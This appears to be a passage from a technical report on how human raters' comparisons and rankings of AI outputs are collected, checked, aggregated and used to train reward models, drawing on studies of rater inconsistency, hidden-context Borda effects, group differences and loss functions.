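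For a full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model assumes that the rater chooses third place as carefully as first, but she may have lost interest by then. If the noise doubles, a gap of 2 looks like a gap of 1, and the better output wins 73% of the time instead of 88%. Huls and colleagues found that first and second choices differed, so an analyst has reason to check by fitting the first choices and the later ones separately. If the later gaps are all smaller by about the same factor, extra noise is enough to explain the difference, and the later choices should carry less weight. If the outputs change order, the rater has probably switched criteria.

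### Preferences made up on the spot

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have preferences at all. They draw on survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, and gave nearly unrelated answers when asked again months later. They call such an answer a non-attitude. A constructed preference has some basis, but the rater forms it on the spot from whatever considerations happen to be in her mind, and may form a different one next time.

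Both kinds of answer should produce unstable scores when a rater judges the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

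The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so the classification isn't independent evidence that raters lack preferences about greetings.

The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the examples show that unstable scores exist but not how common they are. The researchers also report that 136 of 683 pairs with very similar prompts (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater may have given different scores because the responses differed.

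A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a clearer measure of how consistently raters score reworded questions. Raters scored how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. These figures come from 281 pairs of scores, but three pairs of prompts are a small sample of wordings.

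Random utility models can account for some of this inconsistency. If a rater has no preference between two outputs, her repeated choices will split about evenly and the model will correctly give the outputs equal utilities. If random answers are spread evenly across her other comparisons, they shrink the estimated distances between outputs without changing their order. For example, if 30% of her choices are random, the model estimates a gap of 2 as 1.2. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75% of contexts can be a usable sign of a weak preference.

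Their more serious objection is that some of the variation is systematic, depending for example on the wording or the order of presentation, so more data will not average it away. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores.

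All of these data are marks, and comparisons could well be steadier, because a rater who is strict in the morning and generous in the afternoon will change her marks but may keep the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better. Their doubts apply most to judgements about values, harm or tone.

### The same raters in two formats

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), a workshop paper, reports a study in which 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged responses to 720 conversations. Each rater scored responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same responses in pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Two raters judged each item.

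Raters agreed only slightly more when they compared responses than when they marked them. Two raters gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when they compared the responses directly, and on 54% when the researchers derived the verdict from the marks. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for marks. The researchers deliberately gave the raters vague instructions to judge "quality", which probably kept agreement low for both methods.

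Each rater's judgments in the two formats also agreed on only 60% of pairs, which is hardly better than the agreement between two different people. Most of the mismatches were mild, though. In 28% of pairs, the rater expressed a preference in one format and none in the other, and she favoured opposite responses in only 12%. When two raters both compared the responses directly, they favoured opposite ones in 19% of pairs.

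Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that marking and comparing may measure somewhat different things. Their design can't distinguish this from ordinary inconsistency, because no rater repeated the task in the same format. Even a rater with a perfectly stable scale would, under the Bradley–Terry model, repeat her choice only 61% of the time for two outputs whose utilities differ by 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that raters strongly disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats, but with only two raters per item, chance would produce much of that difference.

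### When more than one answer is defensible

Raters in that study chose "no preference" in 20% of their comparisons. If the researchers had forced a choice, those judgements would have looked like any other preference.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) analyse how forced choices hide rating indeterminacy, which occurs when one rater considers several answers correct because the instructions are vague or the item lacks context. Suppose 100 raters must say whether a response is toxic. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, thirty think only "no" is, and thirty accept either and choose at random. On average, they split 55 to 45 in favour of "yes". A group in which 55 raters accept only "yes" and 45 accept only "no" would give the same result.

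Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters answer, forced choices can reveal the underlying pattern only if the instructions cover every case. Adding a "maybe" option meets this condition if raters know to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. On a toxicity task, they ranked eight AI judges by agreement with human ratings. Mistral Small came first when they allowed for every answer that raters found reasonable, but seventh when they used forced choices.

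When a rater can't decide between outputs, the rule she uses to break the tie affects the scores. If she always picks the longer output, for example, longer outputs will score higher than equally good shorter ones. Best–worst questions force fewer of these choices than full rankings do, but she still has to name a best and a worst, even when all four outputs are equally good.

A tie also doesn't always mean that two outputs are equally good. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people have no general, utility-like scale on which they can value everything they choose between. A rater may find a moving poem, A, and a very funny one, B, hard to compare without thinking them equally good. Suppose a clumsy line in B is repaired, and she prefers the new version, B⁺, to B 95% of the time. If A were exactly as good as B, she should also prefer B⁺ to A 95% of the time. If A and B are hard to compare,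 she will still be torn between B⁺ and A.

No set of utilities fits such a rater. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that she picks B⁺ over A 66% of the time and over B 79% of the time, but the true figures are 50% and 95%. None of her preferences reverses the order implied by the others, as one would in a cycle, so a search for cycles would miss this failure.

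### What tests of AI judges add

Researchers have measured cycles directly in AI judges, which can compare every pair cheaply. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) asked three models to compare long answers to questions. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are not estimates for human raters.

Noise around a stable scale could produce rates of this size in people. It is a weaker explanation for these models, because the researchers used settings that minimise randomness and took the majority of three answers. A preference for one position could be partly responsible. If the pairs appear as A and B, B and C, C and A, a judge that always picks the first answer produces a cycle. Reversing the order lowered agreement with human preferences by about 2 percentage points for Gemini and Llama and barely changed it for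 GPT-4o. Those are net changes, however, and many individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

*ELSPR* (2025) attributes cycles in AI judges to the two causes described above for people: differences too small to detect, and criteria that favour different outputs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model's choices mix several internally consistent orderings. The paper fits several orderings instead of one and recovers them from data that look incoherent when pooled. A human rater who switches between accuracy, brevity and warmth would produce the same kind of data, but only human data can show whether people do this when they judge AI outputs.

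### Checks to build into a session

The most useful check is to show a rater some sets twice. Even a rater with a stable scale would repeat her choices less often than most people expect, so a developer should first calculate the expected rate. For the four outputs in the table, which have utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the expected rates come from the maximum-difference model.

| Repeated question | Same answer by guessing | Same answer with a stable scale |
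|---|---|---|
| Pair, utilities 1 apart | 50% | 61% |
| Pair, utilities 2 apart | 50% | 79% |
| Set of four, best pick | 25% | 52% |
| Set of four, worst pick | 25% | 52% |
| Set of four, both picks | 8% | 27% |

A rater who changes at least one of her two picks in most repeated sets may therefore still be consistent with the model. Her choices are a concern if they match her earlier ones no more often than guesses would, or if she reverses her choice between outputs with very different scores. The repeats should come well after the originals, since a rater who remembers her first answer may give it again.

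Repeats can also reveal drift, which is a change in a rater's standards during the session. Drift moves her answers consistently in one direction, while noise moves them in both. If her later answers consistently favour shorter outputs, for example, she is probably getting tired of reading. One rater can repeat only a set or two in ten minutes, so developers need to combine repeats from many raters to see either pattern. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will pass every repeat test even though she is judging the wrong thing.

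Reversing the positions in a repeated pair tests for position bias without requiring extra judgments. Some raters will pick a different output the second time, which means they picked the same side of the screen twice. If noise is the only cause, they should pick the left side twice about as often as the right side twice. Suppose 25 raters change their answer and 20 of them chose the left both times. Noise alone would lead 20 or more of the 25 to choose the left about once in 500 tries. Sets of four need a different check, such as how often each position is chosen as best.

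A tie option shows where a rater has no preference, but it gives up some of comparison's advantage over marking because raters use it differently. One rater will call a tie only when she can't tell the outputs apart, while another will do so whenever the choice takes effort, and the second rater's data will contain less information. Clear instructions about when to call a tie reduce this difference. A developer who wants to keep every choice can ask the rater to pick first and then say whether the difference was large enough to matter. This takes a few more seconds, but the analyst can later count the picks where it wasn't as half a win for each output and see whether the ranking changes.

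## What happens when raters want different things

Pooling answers from raters who pass all of these checks can still produce a misleading ranking. Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each rater is perfectly consistent and answers a best–worst question about all three outputs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked as best | 60% | 40% | 0% |
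| Picked as worst | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Best-minus-worst score | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Borda score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and wins if the analyst counts only best picks. B wins on Borda score and on best-minus-worst score. An output's Borda score is its average chance of beating the other outputs, and B's is 0.7 because B beats A 40% of the time and C every time. In sets of three, the best-minus-worst score is always twice the Borda score minus 1, so both give the same order. In sets of four, the orders can differ because the best-minus-worst score counts second and third place the same.

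Either winner is defensible, since most raters like A best and nobody ranks B last. C's influence on the result is harder to defend. Nobody prefers C to B, but if the developer removes C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and comes first on every measure.

A fitted Bradley–Terry model has the same weakness. If raters see the three pairs equally often, the model puts B about 0.3 above A and predicts that B wins 58% of their direct comparisons, although A wins 60% of them. A moves into first place if raters see A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, or if they see B with C less than a third as often as each of the others. An adaptive program could easily show B with C that rarely, because it avoids pairs with predictable results and all raters agree on the order of B and C.

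### Outputs that divide the raters

An output that half the raters call best and half call worst scores zero, the same as one that nobody picks as either. A developer can distinguish them only by looking at the separate counts of best and worst choices. The difference matters because the divisive output might be worth offering to the people who like it, while the other is merely acceptable to everyone.

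Pairwise comparisons can completely hide disagreement between raters. Suppose half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, equally strongly, and they compare a short, a medium and a long answer. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about length. If the raters instead pick the best of all three, and neighbouring lengths differ by 2 in utility, Luce's rule gives the short and long answers 44% of the picks each and the medium one 12%. Raters with no preference would pick each answer a third of the time.

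In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) assume that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an output's features, with weights that differ from rater to rater. They conclude that one pairwise choice from each rater can't reveal how the weights are distributed, even with unlimited raters, but that one choice among three outputs can if the outputs vary enough. Best–worst answers about three or more outputs include such a choice, which is an argument for using them when raters may disagree.

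An even split can also come from raters who had no preference but had to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can separate lasting differences between raters from ties hidden by forced choices. It proposes adding repeated questions and an option to abstain. Both take some rater time, but the previous section already recommended them for checking individual raters.

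### Why pooled scores follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the result for A and B follows from a general rule. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data used to fit the scores, such as who she is or what instructions she received. When a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to choices with hidden context, the fitted scores rank the outputs in the order of their Borda scores.

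This is because the program adjusts each output's score until the model predicts as many wins for it as it actually had, apart from a small correction for the penalty on large scores. If one output scores higher than another, the model gives it a better chance against every shared opponent and predicts more wins for it, so it must have won more often in the data. If every pair appears equally often, the output with more wins also has the higher Borda score.

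The theorem assumes that a program draws the pairs uniformly at random, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can give any output any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. They learn from limited data, and they have to give similar scores to outputs that they represent similarly. The theorem therefore describes the goal of training, which a particular reward model may not reach.

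In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the result to outputs that appear at unequal rates. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Even with unlimited data, this method ranks outputs by a Borda count that gives more weight to comparisons against outputs that appear more often.

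In one of their examples, two equally large groups disagree about responses 1 and 2. Raising the share of response 3 in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This small change is enough partly because the direct votes on responses 1 and 2 are almost tied. With the example's utilities, response 2 wins 50.2% of those votes, although its average utility is 5 and response 1's is 4.5.

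Many researchers would prefer a ranking by average utility because it accounts for how strongly each rater feels, but the votes don't contain that information. The table gives two populations whose raters rank the outputs exactly as in the example at the start of this section.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, utility to the 60% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Population 1, utility to the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
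| Population 1, average | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Population 2, utility to the 60% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Population 2, utility to the 40% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Population 2, average | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Raters in both populations cast identical votes, but average utility favours A in one and B in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context. Averaging utilities also requires one unit of utility to mean the same to every rater, which comparisons can't establish either.

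The Borda order does match the average when the hidden differences act like independent noise of the same kind on every output. It tends to differ from the average when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training on their choices would make the chatbot mention the grants less often, which would greatly harm the few who need them. *The Sign Estimator* similarly argues that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. But Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences would give the most influence to the raters with the most extreme preferences.

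Borda counts also favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal groups of raters who judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. Medium has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. The margin is tiny, since medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons. A compromise may be sensible if everyone must receive the same summary, but a developer who trains a system to produce the highest-scoring output would get medium summaries, which no group strongly prefers.

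Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60% who prefer A pretend that B is their last choice, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and A wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people who care about the result may.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning to reveal hidden context. The reward model estimates a distribution of utilities for each output instead of a single number. One version estimates a mean and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several fixed utility levels. Both learn from ordinary pairwise choices, so they need no extra rater time and no information about who the raters are.

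The researchers tested this on public data from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. When the mean-and-variance model was trained on only the helpful half, it attributed 11% of the variation in utility to hidden context. The figure was 23% for the harmless half and 47% for the two combined, so the model detected the mixture without labels showing which criterion raters had used.

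They then scored each output by the low end of its estimated range, which penalises outputs that some raters strongly reject. The test used prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The low-end scores from the version with fixed utility levels did so for 13%, though their accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66% instead of 68%. That small loss of accuracy is worth accepting when raters reject an output because it is dangerous, but the same method would also give a low score to a joke that half the raters love and the other half find irritating.

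### How much raters differ by group

The largest study of group differences in this report is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work at Prolific, which recruited the 23,404 participants in the UK and the US. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models from a pool of 28. After at least three turns, participants chose a winner or a tie on four specific qualities and overall.

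Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK, but among those aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older participants in both countries and first overall.

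The figure of 2.8 places probably overstates the disagreement. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so small differences in score could move them several places. But this would affect all three kinds of group, so the gap between age and the other two is more convincing than the figure. Participants also chose their own topics. If older people asked about different things, some of the age difference may reflect which models were good at those topics, rather than different tastes in answers to the same prompt.

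The share of ties depended heavily on the question. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for the overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models were similar on trust, ethics and safety, or that ordinary conversations gave people little basis for judging them. Most conversations were requests for information. If participants had been required to pick a winner, these ties would have looked like disagreement.

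### Giving raters something to disagree about

Raters can reveal different values only if the outputs in the set differ in those values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual way of making sets often prevents this. In a survey for Meta, 15,000 people in five countries each picked their favourite of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. One response was a Llama model's standard answer. The researchers prepared the other three so that two leaned towards opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, and one was balanced.

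Participants' choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. The gap would be smaller on ordinary outputs, because the researchers wrote the survey's responses to bring out differences in values. But because the models lean the same way, a rater who wants a traditional answer may never see one.

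Developers usually fill a set by asking a model the same question several times. On average, only 15% of sets filled this way contained at least one response that leaned towards traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four responses together and make them "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. The share of sets with a response that emphasised economic and physical security rose from 30% to 53%. Raters still read four responses, so the extra variety takes little or no additional time.

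The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from raters in five countries. At least ten raters judged each of more than 2,500 sets. Ten raters could instead have judged ten different sets, but then a developer couldn't tell whether people disagree about any one of them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a smaller survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI generated three of the responses to represent different realistic opinions on how to answer, and added one from GPT-4o. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

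On average, participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average could mean that everyone disagreed occasionally or that a minority disagreed most of the time. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

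In a follow-up, OpenAI asked participants to rank the responses and then rate six criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (a response should do this). Participants could also add their own criteria. These ratings show how much people care, which a ranking can't. They also bring back the problem that raters use scales differently, so one person's 10 may be another's 6.

### What the remedies cost in rater time

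A developer who expects disagreement can replace the single pooled score in several ways.

| Method | What it needs from raters | Extra rater time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for each group | Group membership, and enough answers in every group | High: three groups need three times the answers for the same precision in each |
| Hierarchical model | Group membership | Low: a few questions about the rater |
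| Latent-class model | Several answers from each rater | Low in total, but each rater works longer |
| Personal reward models | Many answers from each rater | High for each rater, unless raters share some structure |

HUMAINE gives an idea of the scale needed for results by group. The median session took about 15 minutes and produced one comparison of two models. The study's roughly 24,000 comparisons therefore took about 6,000 hours, or £54,000 at the participants' rate of £9 an hour. Participants spent much of that time on the conversations, so judging prepared outputs would cost less.

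Petrova and colleagues used a hierarchical model to learn more from those hours. It gives each AI model an overall utility, then adds adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. Fitting the model pulls each adjustment towards zero unless the answers support it, so estimates for small groups draw on everyone else's answers. The researchers then weighted the groups by their share of the census population. But the pull towards zero can hide a real difference in a small group. Because the adjustments add up, the model also can't represent a preference found only among, say, older Democrats.

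Demographic groups may also miss the division that matters. If some people in every age group want detail and others want brevity, scores by age will look much the same. A latent-class model looks for types of rater in the answers themselves:

1. Guess a set of scores for each type, and the share of raters who belong to it.
2. Use each rater's answers to calculate the probability that she belongs to each type.
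3. Refit the scores for each type, weighting every rater's answers by those probabilities. Update the shares and repeat from step 2 until the results settle.

Suppose the two groups in the example are noisy instead of perfectly consistent, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. Before a rater answers, she has a 60% chance of belonging to the larger group. If she picks A over B, the chance rises to 90%, and if she then picks A over C, it rises to 97%. If her first answer is instead B over C, the chance stays at 60%, because both groups make that choice equally often. A developer can therefore identify types of rater from a thousand pairwise answers by 100 raters that it couldn't identify from a thousand answers by 1,000 raters. Collecting the answers needn't take more time, but the developer has to record which ones came from the same person.

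Chidambaram and colleagues use this procedure to train a separate language model for each type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the change to moving from a single-winner election to a multi-winner one. The analyst has to decide how many types to look for, and a type may not correspond to any recognisable group of people.

Some evidence suggests that a few types could cover much of what raters want. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for about 18,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Twenty-one categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, covered over 89% of the distinct reasons. But GPT-4o inferred the reasons from the responses, and nobody asked the voters. In a check, 50 people chose explanations for votes cast by others, which tests whether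 the reasons are plausible but not whether they were the voters' actual reasons.

Personal reward models estimate how each rater would score the outputs. One rater can't judge thousands of outputs, so the model has to learn from other people's answers too. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes that each output has a small number of hidden features and that raters value those features differently. The model uses everyone's comparisons to estimate the features, and each rater's own comparisons to estimate how much she values each one. A new rater still has to answer enough questions for the model to estimate her preferences.

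Shirali and colleagues looked for a way to train one system for everyone without personal reward models. They found that even two answers linked to the same rater allow a partial correction. Their direct method is certain to reach the best average result only if every type of rater judges each pair, and it then learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. If there were five types, each equally likely to prefer either output and independent of the others, it would use one pair in 16 on average. Separate reward models waste fewer judgements but need more computing to train and more storage.

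A developer that knows what each group wants must still decide how to handle the conflict. If the system can tell the groups apart and they differ only in taste, the obvious answer is to serve A to one and B to the other. For a single shared system, Shirali and colleagues recommend choosing the output with the highest average utility. Chidambaram and colleagues would instead minimise the largest regret, meaning the most that any group loses compared with its own favourite. In population 2 in the earlier table, the smaller group loses 3 units if A is chosen, while the larger group loses only 1 if B is chosen, so B wins under both rules. In population 1, the largest loss is 2 units either way, so A and B tie on regret, but A has the higher average utility.

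### Is disagreement an error or a vote?

The right remedy also depends on why the developer consulted raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three views of what a rater's answer represents.

On the extension view, raters apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. If the developer wants A, the 40% who chose B are wrong, and the developer can overrule them. So it makes sense to check raters against answers the developer has already marked.

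On the evidence view, raters help to establish a fact. This may be a fact about the output, such as whether a medical answer is correct. Disagreement then comes from raters' mistakes, which pooling mostly cancels out. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. The fact may also be about people, such as how many find a joke offensive. In that case, a 60–40 split is the finding, and adding raters only makes the estimate more precise.

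On the authority view, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system behaves, like a jury or a small legislature. When they disagree, their choices count as votes. Choosing between a majority rule, which picks A, and a Borda count, which picks B, is a question of fairness that no test of accuracy can settle. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is the wrong measure of quality on this view, because representative raters have no reason to agree. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority would take away their votes.

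According to Coyne, raters gain this authority only if they are representative and the developer has agreed to be bound by their answers. OpenAI's survey met neither condition. All its participants could read English, and OpenAI reviewed their preferences internally before deciding which changes to adopt. It treated the answers as advice, so they were closer to evidence about public opinion than to votes.

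Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into separate questions and choosing the appropriate view of disagreement for each. A developer could ask doctors whether a medical answer is correct and pool their judgements, then ask a representative group about its tone and keep the disagreement. Both groups have to read the same outputs, so the reading time roughly doubles. If one group can answer both questions, the second question adds only the time it takes to decide, because the raters have already read the outputs.

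## Training a reward model on choices from sets

A reward model has to score outputs that no rater has seen, so it can't store one utility per output, as the fits described so far do. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its scores predict the raters' answers. In the basic methods below, the loss for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss is 0 for a probability of 100% and 0.69 for a probability of 50%.

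Each kind of question has its own loss. Three papers from OpenAI, published between 2019 and 2022, asked raters three different kinds of question.

### Best of four, then pairs, then rankings

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed raters a prompt with four outputs and asked them to pick the best. They asked for a choice instead of a score because people in early experiments had found it hard to score outputs consistently on a fine scale. They used four outputs instead of two to spread the time spent reading the prompt over more outputs.

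That saving is large when the prompt is long. With a 1,000-word article and 100-word summaries, a rater reads 1,200 words to compare a pair, which yields at most 1 bit of information. Picking the best of four requires reading 1,400 words and yields up to 2 bits. But according to the theoretical analysis in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), finding a nearly best item by picking only the winner from larger sets takes the same order of questions as comparing pairs, whereas ranking the top few in each set takes fewer.

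5,000 choices were enough to train a model to continue a text in a positive or descriptive style. Raters preferred the trained model's output to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style, and 20,000 choices gave hardly any improvement. Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 choices the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. On summaries of posts from the website Reddit, the researchers picked the same best output as the hired raters only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%.

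*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) returned to comparing pairs. Raters first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the original post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The loss used only which summary they preferred. The paper cites earlier research in support of using comparisons rather than scores.

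The resulting models wrote summaries that raters preferred to the human-written ones. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, trained their raters more closely and collected the answers in large batches, so this result doesn't show that pairs work better than sets of four. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a subset of the pairs, but guessing would give 50%.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters saw four to nine outputs for each prompt. They scored each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained invented facts, and then ranked the whole set. The researchers said they used rankings to collect comparisons faster. They trained the reward model only on the rankings.

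The instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs before training. A tie is evidence that two scores should be close. Counting it as half a win for each output would have kept that evidence.

### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

A ranking of nine outputs gives the order of 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. A rater who compared each pair separately would read 72 outputs, counting repeats, instead of nine. But the 36 pairs from a ranking contain much less information than 36 separate comparisons could. Nine outputs can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking yields at most 18.5 bits, while 36 separate comparisons could yield 36 bits.

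Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset and treated each pair as a separate example. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data: it learned details of the training examples that didn't help it score new answers. Each of the nine outputs appears in eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the model eight times on the same output, and such models already tended to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

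The solution was to process all the pairs from a prompt together. The model scores each of the nine outputs once, and the loss for all 36 pairs is calculated from those scores and used in a single adjustment. This also saves computing, because the model doesn't score an output again for every pair it appears in. Each adjustment used 64 prompts, and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

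The loss for each ranking is the average over its pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs, which has 36 pairs, counts as much as a ranking of four, which has six. This stops long rankings from dominating the training, but it probably gives them too little weight, since they contain more information and take raters longer.

To test the reward model on new raters, the researchers divided their raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The model predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a rater's choice almost as well as another rater's answer would.

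### The losses side by side

The table gives the loss for each kind of answer about four outputs with scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. For the best–worst answer, S is again the sum of e⁽ᵇᵉˢᵗ ⁻ ʷᵒʳˢᵗ⁾ over all 12 possible answers.

| Rater's answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| A over B | −ln [eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)] |
| A is best | −ln [eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ)] |
| A, B, C, D in order, split into pairs | The first loss, averaged over all six pairs |
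| A, B, C, D in order, Plackett–Luce | −ln [eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ)] − ln [eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ)] − ln [eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵈ)] |
| A is best, D is worst | −ln [e⁽ᵃ⁻ᵈ⁾ / S] |

Stiennon and colleagues used the first loss, Ziegler and colleagues the second (which their paper prints without its minus sign), and Ouyang and colleagues the third. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies the fourth to rankings like those for InstructGPT. The last loss follows from the maximum-difference model.

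Suppose a rater ranks three outputs in the order A, B, C, and the model currently scores them 2, 1 and 0. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives losses of 0.313 for A over B, 0.313 for B over C and 0.127 for A over C. Their sum is 0.753 and their average is 0.251. The Plackett–Luce loss is 0.721, the sum of 0.408 for picking A first and 0.313 for picking B from the remaining two.

The totals matter less than their effect on training. The next table shows how strongly each loss would raise (+) or lower (−) each score in a small training step, if the step could change the three scores independently.

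| Loss | Value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, added up | 0.753 | +0.388 | 0 | −0.388 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.721 | +0.335 | +0.024 | −0.359 |
| Best and worst | 0.617 | +0.299 | 0 | −0.299 |
| Best only | 0.408 | +0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| A over C only | 0.127 | +0.119 | 0 | −0.119 |

The first three rows are similar because the best and worst of three outputs determine the whole ranking. The best-only loss lowers B's score more than C's, although the rater preferred B to C. This loss doesn't include which output came second, so it mostly lowers the score closer to the winner's, which is B's.

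Splitting a ranking into pairs makes the training loss more sensitive to a single mistake. If the rater misreads C and puts it first, but keeps A above B, two of the three pairs are wrong. The summed pairwise loss rises by 3 and the Plackett–Luce loss by 2.

That is an argument for Plackett–Luce, but studies of its performance have had mixed results. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) summarises work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under the Plackett–Luce model if the sets are chosen well. However, their method that split the same rankings into pairs was faster to compute and did better in experiments. Xu and Kankanhalli found that both models can become unstable when preferences are almost certain, because small changes in one comparison then cause large changes in others. They proved that Plackett–Luce is the more robust of the two.

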